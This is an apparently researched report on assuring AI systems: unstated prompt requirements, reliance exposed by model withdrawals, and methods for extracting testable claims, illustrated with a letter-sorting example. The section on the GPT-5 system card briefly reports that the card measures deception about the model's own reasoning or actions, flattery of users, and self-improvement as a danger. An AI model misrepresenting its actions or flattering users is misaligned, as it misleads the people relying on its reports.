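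The researchers chose three tasks, which were giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each task. Travel advice, for example, should mention visa rules and warn about bad weather. Some came from prompts that developers had published. To find others, the researchers had a language model brainstorm possible failures and analyse the mistakes of weaker models. They kept every requirement from the published prompts and any other that at least one of three annotators considered important.

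Each test prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the list so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts, which let them compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. They also built a validator for each requirement to check whether an answer met it. Some validators were short programs that did things like count characters, and the others used a language model that followed a written plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them.

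The main test covered three models: Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering. On average, accuracy was 22.6% lower when a requirement was unstated. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

| Requirement | Share of cases in which models reliably met it unstated |
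|---|---|
| Concerns format | 70.7% |
| Concerns content | 39.9% |
| Concerns style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Came from a published prompt | 65.2% |
| Came from brainstorming | 40.0% |
| Came from analysis of mistakes | 21.5% |

The published prompts often asked for things that the models did anyway. Only 14.3% of the requirements from those prompts were conditional, such as a warning that matters only for a trip in the rainy season, although models missed these most often. Developers were therefore filling much of the prompt with unnecessary instructions and leaving out some that they most needed to include.

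#### Why trial and error finds so little

Many developers write a short prompt, read some of the results and add an instruction when they see something wrong. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how many results a developer would have to read to discover a missing requirement:

*N* = log(1 − *s*) / log(1 − *r* × *v* × *n*)

Here *s* is the developer's desired chance of discovery, *r* is the share of cases to which the requirement applies, *v* is how often the model violates it in those cases, and *n* is the chance that the developer notices a violation. The formula treats the cases as independent. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer notices every violation, the developer needs 29 results for a 95% chance of discovery.

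Rarer cases require checking far more letters. Suppose one letter in 500 at the benefits office is an undated, handwritten note from someone who has run out of food. If the sorter misses half of these notes, even a caseworker who never overlooks a mistake would have to check about 3,000 letters to have a 95% chance of finding one. Someone who tries the sorter on 50 letters will almost certainly not learn that the office relies on it to recognise such notes.

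#### What happened after a model update

Unstated behaviour was also less stable across three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour about the same or improved it. But 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, product descriptions became, on average, 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support when the prompt did not ask for these things.

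Relying on default behaviour is dangerous because it can regress even when developers change nothing, and they have no reason to test for something they never knew they were getting. But a regression in a test does not necessarily mean harm to a business. Some of the 60 requirements mattered to only one annotator, and Yang and colleagues did not study developers at work.

#### Why stating everything also hurt

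Models meet each requirement less often when a prompt states many, which limits the obvious remedy of putting every requirement in the prompt. When a prompt stated just one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 79.7%. If failures were independent, which they probably aren't, an answer would meet all 19 requirements about 78% of the time at a rate of 98.7% for each, but less than 5% of the time at 85.0%.

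Conflicts between requirements caused part of the loss. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement reduced accuracy on the other by more than 5%. For example, it is hard to explain code in a way that suits a beginner while also describing how the code handles errors. But accuracy also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples when explaining code if the prompt contained the long list. Yang and colleagues attribute such cases to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

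Searching for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by more than 40%, mostly because the search dropped requirements that the model met anyway. The researchers still checked every requirement, stated or not, and recommend that developers do the same after each update. A team can therefore keep a long list of claims without making the prompt worse, if most of them stay out of the prompt. The benefits office could leave "treat court letters as urgent" out of its instructions because the sorter already does so, and still test for it every month.

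#### Whether newer models behave differently

Yang and colleagues report that their results also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model from 2025. On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models reliably met 25.1% of unstated requirements. Unstated requirements were again nearly twice as likely to regress as stated ones, at 4.3% against 2.3%. The exact percentages are out of date, because all these models are at least a year older than those on sale in late 2026. The better models in the main test filled more gaps, with o3-mini doing so in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama. If that trend has continued, today's models meet more unstated requirements and handle long lists of requirements better. Teams would then depend on more behaviour that they haven't written down, and they would have fewer failures to learn from.

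Later work on programming suggests that the problem persists. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write several programs for the same incomplete task. A developer could take differences between the programs as a sign that the task description was incomplete, and on average the programs did differ more than usual. But all ten programs behaved identically for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the incomplete tasks from MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises. These programs all followed the same interpretation, often the wrong one, so running the model again would not have revealed the gap in the description.

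Models can ask for missing information, but someone has to know the answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that vague prompts caused large losses that were hard to reduce without information from the user. When guidelines helped models ask the user for what was missing, the share of incomplete MBPP tasks they solved on the first attempt rose by 33 percentage points. Such questions would help a developer who forgot to mention what the program should do, but not a team that has never decided what it should do.

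Stating more detail can also make results worse. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) lists 54 cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a wrong program for a programming problem, then a correct one when a detail was removed. In nine of them, a stated limit, such as the maximum size of the input, had led the model to try a clever but faulty shortcut, and without the limit it wrote a simpler program that worked. The list contains only successes, so it doesn't show that vague descriptions are better on average.

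### Teams that build agents

Agents pursue a goal through a chain of actions and may take steps that nobody foresaw, so a team has more to specify. Research on how developers decide what to require of them is at an early stage. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a review from November 2026, finds that studies of agents' configuration show how developers record expectations once they have started to specify behaviour. Researchers still need to investigate how developers identify the people affected, learn what those people need and reach agreement.

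One study in the review did start with the users. Axetorn and colleagues interviewed six employees about what would make them trust a chatbot for human resources questions, and refined the results in a two-day workshop with five AI experts. They then turned the employees' concerns into explicit requirements, built prototypes and held follow-up interviews. Employees could evidently describe what they needed when asked, but the study covered only six of them and one kind of chatbot, so it provides little evidence about how agent teams usually work.

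Yang and colleagues also tested an agent that builds websites, using a prompt with 25 requirements from an online community of programmers. The agent met only 44% of the requirements on average, and the best automatic rewrite of the prompt raised this to 54%. The agent used a fairly small open model, so a leading model would probably do better, but writing a requirement down clearly did not guarantee that the agent would meet it.

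### Reliance that a withdrawal exposes

Another way to learn what people rely on is to see what happens when they lose it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. People protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

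*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #Keep4o from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described emotional attachment. Some posts expressed both, and nearly six in ten fitted none of the study's categories. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Others had learned the model's quirks and built prompts and processes around them, so even a more capable model could not replace it.

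The episode resembles a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for many people without researchers arranging it. It also revealed an assumption OpenAI had made. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that the company had treated a more advanced model as a replacement, but later acknowledged that some users needed more time to move their existing uses and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

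It has serious flaws as an experiment, though. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the same time as it introduced GPT-5, so complaints about losing the old model are hard to separate from complaints about the new one. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so we can't tell from them how many ChatGPT users relied on GPT-4o. They also leave out people who switched to another model without complaining.

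People who miss a model may also be wrong about what they miss. Users called its successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of successive GPT models, concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, a team could have tested the claim "the model must be as empathetic as before" and still missed what users had lost. The protest showed that some people relied on the model, but someone would still have had to work out which of its properties mattered to them.

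OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that by then users were disputing not only access but also whether the replacements were adequate and how OpenAI managed changes to a model in service. For instance, OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. So even people who knew they relied on GPT-4o could not be sure of getting it.

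Developers using the model through OpenAI's programming interface lost access to the updated version from ChatGPT on 17 February, when OpenAI withdrew "chatgpt-4o-latest". The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024, so developers who relied on later behaviour had no exact copy to return to or compare with a replacement.

#### Two Anthropic models in June 2026

Businesses faced a more abrupt withdrawal in 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S.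 government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

Two industry analyst firms told customers how to respond. Gartner's *First Takes* advised them to identify every affected process and find out which teams had built working practices around the models. Forrester's *Total Recall* called for customers to inventory every workflow tied to a single model and to test substitutes before they needed them. The advice suggests that the analysts expected many customers to lack such a list, but it doesn't show what those customers found when they looked. Fable 5 had also been on general release for only three days, which left little time for habits to form around it.

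An inventory of this kind would show where a team uses an AI system, but use is only part of reliance. The benefits office could search its software, find that the letter sorter runs on Fable 5 and arrange a substitute, but it would not learn about the 15-day rule from that search. If the substitute sorted letters a little differently, the office could miss eviction notices even with a complete inventory.

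### Teams that would rather not write it down

Some teams know what they rely on but prefer not to record it. Of the 50 studies that Nahar and colleagues combined, eight reported that organisations gave practitioners too little incentive, money or training to pursue qualities such as fairness and safety. Practitioners also blamed weak incentives and vague guidance for poor documentation. Some said they waited for customers to complain about unfairness instead of looking for it.

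Teams have understandable reasons not to state what they rely on. A manager who writes that ten urgent letters a month may wait three weeks has acknowledged a decision that will hurt somebody, and anyone can later compare the figure with the results. Without a figure, the same ten delays look like bad luck. These incentives can keep teams from writing claims down, whether or not they are a good argument against doing so.

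The studies do not show how common each problem is. The 17% of respondents whose projects documented no requirements may have had none in mind, or may have agreed them in meetings without writing them down. Yang and colleagues accept that developers may not care enough about some behaviour to specify it, but think it at least as likely that current working practices hide the gaps until something goes wrong. Interviews probably understate teams' reluctance to commit to goals, because it is easier to tell a researcher that the goals were unclear than to admit not wanting to be held to them.

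Leaving a requirement out of a prompt doesn't necessarily indicate either problem. If the developer has recorded the requirement elsewhere and tests it after updates, the reliance isn't hidden.

Someone could ask the benefits office manager how many urgent letters a month may wait before the office should stop using the sorter. A manager who doesn't know might guess, or give a figure that the caseworkers find absurd. A manager who prefers not to say might give a sensible figure in conversation but object to seeing it in the minutes. These reactions don't prove which is the case, since people also hesitate to record a figure they have only just thought of. A manager who objects to the minutes may need someone more senior to share responsibility for the figure, and further interviews would add little. A manager who doesn't know needs help from people who understand the post, and would probably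 write "sort the post accurately" again if simply told to put something in writing.

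## How claims are extracted from people, documents and running systems

Before a manager can say how many urgent letters may wait, somebody has to find out what people expect of the sorter. An established method for building assurance cases starts after that work. Tim Kelly published it in 1998, and Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, list its six steps:

1. Identify the goals (claims) to support.
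2. Define the basis for stating them.
3. Identify a strategy, or line of argument, to support them.
4. Define the basis for the strategy.
5. Elaborate the strategy.
6. Identify the basic solution, meaning the evidence.

The benefits office would get stuck at the second of Kelly's steps because it has a goal, "sort the post accurately", but nobody has agreed what counts as accurate or urgent. Claim extraction gives a team what it needs for the first two steps.

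### A procedure in eight steps

Each step in the procedure below has a basis in published work, but no single publication sets out the whole procedure. Evidence for one of the methods it borrows from isn't evidence that the combination works.

1. **Name the decision and who acts on it.** The decision corresponds to FDA's "question of interest". To find out who acts on it, a team can borrow from Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, who have interviewers ask users how they get from the model's output to a decision. At the benefits office, the decision is which letters to open today, and the caseworkers act on it.

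2. **State the model's role and scope.** This is FDA's context of use. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024), in *AI Assurance*, describe a process from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, that also covers the system's interactions with other systems and its foreseeable misuse. A manager might, for example, start using the sorter's count of urgent letters to judge how hard each caseworker works.

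3. **Ask what happens if the output is wrong or missing, and who would notice.** FDA's guidance covers the harm from a wrong decision. Kim and colleagues supply questions about who monitors the system and what would make its leaders shut it down. The question about missing output reflects what analysts told businesses after Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. If the sorter misses an eviction notice, the first person to notice is probably the tenant.

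4. **Collect expectations from prompts, contracts, sales material, logs and incident records.** Kim and colleagues gather data, code and documentation as well as interviewing people, and Robbins and colleagues suggest looking at known problems in similar systems. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, wrote for the US Department of Defense and want programmes to keep collecting operators' feedback and records of failures after a system enters service. The synthesis adds prompts, contracts and sales material, because people may depend on what these promise.

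5. **Write each expectation as a true-or-false sentence.** The ISO/IEC/IEEE definition requires this, and so do Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, which introduces a strict style of assurance case. "Evictions are a priority" becomes "A caseworker opens every letter about an eviction on the day it arrives." The sentence may be false, and the office may decide it doesn't need it to be true, but people can now disagree about it.

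6. **Sharpen the vague words.** In Assurance 2.0 this step is concretion, and it needs a justification of its own.

7. **Ask what else must be true.** Zave and Jackson's scheme and Dewar's search for load-bearing assumptions both help here. Sometimes a team suspects a gap but can't say what is in it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a claim labelled "something missing here", which stays in the case without support until somebody works out what belongs there.

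8. **Assign an owner and a test.** Robbins and colleagues require testable requirements and named parties for each assurance activity. Kapusta and colleagues have teams decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept it. Giving every claim its own owner goes a little further than either. The owner's job is to know whether the claim still holds after, say, a new release.

A team usually repeats the steps, as Kapusta and colleagues expect in their own process. "Define assurance claims" is the fifth of their eight preparatory steps, after the team has described the need, the system and its use. They supply the main claim, which is that the system will, within its scope, achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. But they describe each step only at a high level, so a team still has to work out which smaller claims would make the main claim true of its own system.

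Some people can't answer questions about outcomes and risks in the abstract. Robbins and colleagues suggest letting stakeholders try an early prototype, even a paper one. The benefits office could print 30 letters, put them in two piles as the sorter would, and ask caseworkers which placements they couldn't accept. Each objection contains an expectation the office can write down.

#### Choosing a test that could count against the claim

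The test in step 8 is worth running only if its result would probably differ were the claim false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with measures from confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that studies how far evidence supports a hypothesis. One of them, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near zero means the evidence does little to show whether the claim is true or false, and a negative value means it counts against the claim.

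Suppose the office proposes to check the sorter by counting complaints. It guesses that a month without complaints has a probability of 0.9 if the sorter meets its limit and 0.8 if it doesn't, because few tenants complain either way. The measure is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06. The sorter might have a 0.8 probability of passing a test on labelled letters if the claim is true and 0.04 if it is false, which gives a measure of about 0.90. All four probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on such judgements. They think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to identify a useless test, as they would be here.

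### Concretion and the claim that justifies it

Assurance 2.0 allows only five kinds of argument step. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived these "blocks" from an analysis of real cases. Evidence incorporation connects a measurement to a claim about what was measured. Substitution moves from a claim about one property or description of the system to a claim about another. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard, and calculation works out one value from others. Concretion replaces a general claim with a more precise one.

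A claim at the top of an assurance case can be vague, as long as the team makes it precise further down and defends how it does so. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) gives "The train is safe" as an example of a claim, and nobody could test that sentence as it stands.

The defence goes into a **side-claim**, an extra claim whose job is to make the step follow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write the rule as

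W ∧ S ⊃ C

where C is the general claim, S is the precise one and W is the side-claim. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ⊃ means "implies". In their example, C is "the system shall be correct" and S is that the system shall satisfy its high-level requirements. W would have to be something like "the high-level requirements cover everything that 'correct' means here". If the requirements leave out a function that the users need, W is false, and meeting every requirement doesn't make the system correct.

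The rule has the same form as Zave and Jackson's, but their W describes the system's surroundings, such as when staff open the piles, while the side-claim in a concretion is mostly about what a word means to the people who use it.

#### "Sort the post accurately"

The benefits office first has to turn its instruction into a claim, "Release 3 sorts the post accurately." The table shows two ways to make that claim precise. The limits in both are placeholders.

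| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| General claim (C) | Release 3 sorts the post accurately | Release 3 sorts the post accurately |
| Precise claim (S) | It puts at least 95% of all letters in the right pile | It marks at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent, and no more than 600 letters a month in total |
| Side-claim (W) | A mistake matters equally whichever pile the letter lands in, and 95% is enough | "Accurately" means that urgent letters reach a caseworker quickly, and these two limits are enough for that |

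The first precise claim looks reasonable, and a supplier could easily propose it. But the model that marks every letter routine satisfies it by scoring 98%, so a test would not expose the problem. Any caseworker who read the side-claim would see that it is false, and the office could then reject this concretion before collecting any test letters.

The second side-claim is more plausible but also needs support, most of which doesn't come from testing the sorter. The office would need a record that its caseworkers agree on what "urgent" means, a check that staff can open about 30 urgent letters each working day, and a decision by someone with authority that ten missed letters a month are acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, allow a team to argue for a side-claim, develop it as a separate case, or leave it as an explicit assumption. If the manager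 hasn't yet approved the figure of ten, the office can leave the side-claim as an assumption, and a reviewer will see that nobody has made the decision.

The precise claim contains two limits, so the next step would be to split it into two claims, one for each limit, and give each its own test.

#### Challenging the side-claim

Anyone can challenge a side-claim with a **defeater**, a recorded reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument for it. Suppose 20 of the 200 urgent letters each month are handwritten notes from people who have run out of food. A caseworker objects that the sorter could miss ten of those notes, catch every other urgent letter, and still reach 95%. If that would be unacceptable, the two limits are not enough and the side-claim is false.

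The office can then investigate. If the objection is mistaken, the office keeps it on record with the answer so that the next person with the same worry can read both. If the objection is right, the office can change the precise claim, perhaps by adding a separate limit for these notes, or accept the problem as a residual risk, provided that somebody decides this deliberately and writes it down.

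Bloomfield and Rushby also show how doubt about a side-claim lowers confidence in the claim above it. Suppose the office is 95% confident in the precise claim but only 80% confident that it captures what staff mean by accurate. Multiplying the two gives 76% confidence in the general claim. A more cautious method adds the doubts, 5% and 20%, which leaves 75%. Bloomfield and Rushby don't consider either method "correct", and they would calculate such figures only after reviewers had accepted the argument. But with either method, even a perfect test of the precise claim could not raise confidence in the general claim above 80%, so the office would do better to spend the next week talking to caseworkers than labelling more letters.

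A side-claim can also become an empty formality. If the manager decrees that "accurate" means sorting 95% of urgent letters correctly, the side-claim is true by definition and no defeater can apply to it. The argument would be valid, but it would only show that the sorter meets the manager's definition, and the caseworkers would still be relying on something else. The side-claim should instead refer to what people need from the sorter, as the second one in the table does.

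Bloomfield and Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 partly in response to new challenges such as autonomous systems that depend on machine learning. But they also warn that finding reasons to believe claims about an existing AI system may be infeasible, because such systems lack the structure and design that could provide them. Concretion avoids much of this difficulty, since a team can settle what a claim means without knowing how the model works, but the team still faces it when supporting the precise claim. Bloomfield and Rushby base their case for the method on logic and on experience with earlier assurance cases. This is a good argument for writing side-claims down, but it doesn't show how much better the resulting claims are.

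### Extracting claims by interview

Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed their framework for outside assessors who examine an AI system and how an organisation built it. The assessor first identifies named people in six roles, then interviews them about eight stages in the system's life: value proposition, problem formulation, data collection, data processing, statistical modelling, testing and validation, deployment, and monitoring. In the value proposition stage, the organisation decides what problem the system should solve and whether AI improves on current methods.

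The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then rates the process and its outcomes against a table of good practice, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". This leads to a report with an overall grade and recommendations.

This is a way of grading an organisation's practices, so using it to extract claims is an adaptation, but its interview questions suit the purpose well. The table gives one question for each role, slightly shortened.

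| Role | What people in it do | A question for them |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals and policies | What would make you shut the system down? |
| Designers | Turn an organisation's needs into a technical problem | How did you translate the real problem into an AI problem? |
| Developers | Prepare data and train models | Why do you measure performance in this way? |
| Deployers | Pilot the system and fit it into existing work | What are its primary, secondary and unintended uses? |
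| End-users | Act on the output | How do you use the output to make a decision? |
| Impacted communities | Live with the effects, or represent those who do | How could this model affect you? |

The question about shutting the system down is probably the most useful for finding a limit, because a leader has to imagine a result bad enough to act on. The protocol lists it as an optional follow-up if time permits, but a team extracting claims should ask it first.

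Interviewers also ask everyone, at every stage, who they think should be responsible for the key decisions. At the benefits office, the supplier might say that the office decides what counts as urgent, while the office thinks the supplier settled that in training. Together, these answers show that neither takes responsibility for defining "urgent", although neither answer is a claim about the sorter itself.

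#### The two pilots

Two members of the research team tried the framework on two real systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a private company's tool for tagging business documents to speed up later processing. The company had already stopped using it when the researchers interviewed four employees. The second was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, which was still testing it. The researchers interviewed seven people there, including three end-users. Each of the 11 interviews lasted one to two hours. The researchers revised the questions between the pilots because the first had exposed gaps in them for some roles and stages.

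An interviewee in a leadership role at the company attributed the document tool to pressure from the business to show that it was "doing something in the AI domain". There was little evidence that the project was technically feasible, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The developers had meant to help end-users with their daily work but had not consulted them enough at the start. The tool did badly in testing and was never deployed. The project depended on the claim that these employees wanted documents tagged this way, which one early conversation with them could have tested.

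At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the model ultimately affected people but had no way to find out. This suggests a claim somebody should write down, perhaps that people in greatest need are more likely to get housing with the tool than under the old process. It also suggests that the agency had no test for such a claim, or at least none that reached the staff who would use the output.

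Both teams had changed since their projects began. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and one interviewee found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. These are only two projects, but they support practitioners' reports in earlier studies that knowledge leaves with the staff. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can afford only one assessment, it should probably come early, when people still remember their reasons and changes cost less.

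#### Limits of the interviews

The same end-user at the housing agency said the framework was so far from their usual way of thinking that they didn't know whether they had been helpful. They also doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions. The researchers didn't interview any of those people in either pilot, so the sixth role remains untested. An interviewer at the benefits office would do better to ask a tenant "What happened the last time a letter of yours got a late reply?" than to ask about the impact of a model.

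Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, found through their own networks and referrals. Most thought the framework sound and usable. One said it was less applicable to general-purpose AI systems, which matters because many teams now build on them. Another couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

The researchers call their evidence exploratory. They did not collect either system's data, performance records or documentation, so the pilots tested the interviews without the documents that should accompany them. Both pilots looked back at existing systems, and neither followed an organisation to see whether it improved. The researchers were also testing their own framework. Problems came up in both pilots, but Kim and colleagues accept that other studies have reported similar ones, and a simpler set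 of conversations might have found them too.

### Extracting claims from documents

Documents remain available when the people who wrote them have left or won't talk. AI companies publish system cards, which describe a system's abilities, its risks and the tests the company ran. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (2026), Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues found 74 claims in OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 and traced them to 22 requirements that the card implies but doesn't set out.

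Any statement about what the system can or cannot do, or about a threat that OpenAI had reduced, counted as a claim. This is much looser than the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, so many of the 74 claims would need to be more precise before anyone could test them.

#### How the annotators worked

Two annotators, one with a background in AI safety and one in machine learning, looked for claims in the card. They then met a third expert, a specialist in requirements and safety-critical systems, to compare findings and agree on a list. These meetings took about ten hours over three weeks. The annotators linked every claim to the text it came from so that others could check it.

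Next, the two annotators wrote down the requirement that each claim seemed to serve, and the third expert helped them merge duplicates and tidy the wording. For each ambiguous term, they used the card's own definition if it had one and otherwise found one elsewhere, as they did for "sycophantic behavior", which they looked up on Wikipedia. The card defines "deception" as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The annotators concluded that a model could be biased without being deceptive, so they didn't link the card's results on bias to the requirement about deception.

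The three experts reached consensus, but the study doesn't report how often the two annotators had agreed before they met. Two other people might well have divided the text into 60 claims or 90, so the totals are best taken as one careful reading of the card.

#### What the card covers heavily and lightly

Of the 74 claims, 29 (39%) support the same requirement, that GPT-5 should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons and should do no better at this than earlier models. Most of these claims (23) support no other requirement. OpenAI had reasons to concentrate here, since its risk framework singles out this category and a failure could kill many people.

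Even a large set of claims can cover a requirement unevenly. When Khuu and colleagues diagrammed the argument for this requirement, they found that the part about chemical weapons rested on one threshold assessment and on OpenAI's safeguards, while the part about biological weapons had three further lines of support. The safeguards accounted for half of the evidence for the requirement, so one failure could remove half of its support.

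"GPT-5 shall be fair" is at the other extreme. It has one claim behind it, which rests on a single benchmark, BBQ, a set of questions for measuring social bias. According to Khuu and colleagues, the card names the benchmark and gives the raw results without defining fairness or saying which aspects of it matter. In Assurance 2.0 terms, this is a concretion without a side-claim. C is "GPT-5 is fair", S is a set of BBQ results, and the missing side-claim, W, would have to be that good results on BBQ are enough for fairness wherever people use the model. Khuu and colleagues cite work showing that the benchmark needed new questions to reflect social biases in Korea, which is a defeater for such a broad side-claim. An employer who wanted to screen job applications with GPT-5 would need a different claim and a different test.

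#### Claims that only compare

Nine of the 22 requirements refer to earlier models, and seven of those set no other standard. For example, GPT-5 should hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact), deceive less and flatter users less than its predecessors. These statements can be true or false, and they are useful to people who already know that the old model was good enough for their work.

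Claims that a new release is better than the last one don't help readers very much unless they know how the last one performed. If release 2 of an office's letter sorter missed half of all urgent letters and release 3 misses 45%, release 3 is better but still useless to the office. To turn the comparison into a claim it could rely on, the office would have to find out how many urgent letters release 2 missed, and on what kind of post.

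One requirement commits OpenAI to continuing research on emotional dependence among users. Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card to support it. Because the requirement doesn't describe the model's behaviour, a customer could ask OpenAI whether the research is continuing but couldn't check by testing GPT-5.

#### What the authors of the card might have said

The annotators reconstructed the 22 requirements from the card. OpenAI didn't write "GPT-5 shall be fair", and it may have had a much more exact requirement that it chose not to publish. Khuu and colleagues did not interview the card's writers, and say such interviews would be needed to find out how far the writers agree with the list.

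At least one item suggests that they might not. The list includes a requirement that GPT-5 "shall maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope". The annotators took this topic from OpenAI's risk framework, which tracks self-improvement as a danger, and they appear to have mistaken the danger for a goal. A short conversation with one of the card's writers would probably have corrected this. The annotators were experienced and worked slowly, so a busy team reading a supplier's brochure should expect to make similar mistakes.

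The study covers only the card for GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Khuu and colleagues say its findings agree with their earlier, preliminary look at cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The GPT-5 card has about 60 pages and the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200, so reading cards by hand is becoming more work. Khuu and colleagues read the card by hand because they think automatic extraction tends to invent things and lacks detail, but they didn't compare the two approaches.

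### What interviews, documents and logs reveal

Logs and incident records are a third source of claims, but the published methods offer less guidance on using them. Kapusta and colleagues tell programmes to monitor a system and review what they collect, but don't explain how to turn a log entry into a claim. The table compares the three sources, with an invented finding from the benefits office for each.

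| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses | A finding at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, priorities, and disagreements about what a word means | Habits that people no longer notice, people whom nobody invites, and things they would rather not say | A caseworker expects to see eviction letters on the day they arrive |
| Documents | Promises, definitions and decisions that have outlasted their authors | What the writers meant, what they left out, and what people do in practice | The supplier promises only to "help staff prioritise correspondence" |
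| Logs and incident records | What people did and how often, including users whom the team didn't know about | Reasons, mistakes that nobody noticed, and cases that never entered the system | The housing team looks up the size of the urgent pile every Monday |

Only a log is likely to reveal the housing team's habit, because the office wouldn't think to interview a team that has never used the sorter, and no contract mentions the habit. Somebody would still have to ask the team why it wants the number. If the team plans home visits around that number, as in the earlier example, a release that marks twice as many letters urgent would disrupt those visits, even if every label were defensible.

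A log can mislead a team about how well a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby call observations without a link to a claim "merely data". *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this link into a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, and a useful claim, which states what it means. Suppose the log shows that staff moved four letters from the routine pile to the urgent pile in May. That is the measured claim, and it doesn't support the useful claim that the sorter missed only four. The deadline in a missed letter may have passed by the time staff open the routine pile, and then nobody bothers to re-mark it. The log also omits letters that went into the routine pile straight from the front desk.

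Incident records are biased towards harm that somebody noticed and reported. A tenant who loses a home because of a late reply may never learn that their letter was misfiled. An empty incident file is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong, but a single entry can be very informative because it usually describes an expectation the system failed to meet.

The sources are most useful when they conflict. For example, the supplier promises to help staff prioritise letters, the caseworker expects to see eviction letters the same day, and the log shows that routine letters wait three weeks. Comparing them shows that the caseworker relies on a same-day service the supplier never offered. This is dangerous because an eviction letter wrongly treated as routine could wait three weeks.

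It is probably best to read the documents and logs first and bring real cases to the interviews. The end-user at the housing agency struggled with general questions, but a question like "This letter waited 13 days. Did that matter?" is much easier to answer. But an interviewer who arrives with a folder of letters may ask only about problems that left a record. An open question at the end, such as what the person would check first after a new release, gives them a chance to mention something else.

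To decide when to stop collecting expectations, a team can use Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for assurance cases, which is to stop when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. If one caseworker would like the urgent pile in alphabetical order, the benefits office can leave that off the list, because it won't affect whether the office uses the sorter or how long letters may wait. The rule is hard to apply because the expectation that would change the decision may belong to someone the office hasn't asked, so before it stops, the office should at least have spoken to a tenant and to whoever opens the post at the front desk.

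## Setting a measurable tolerance

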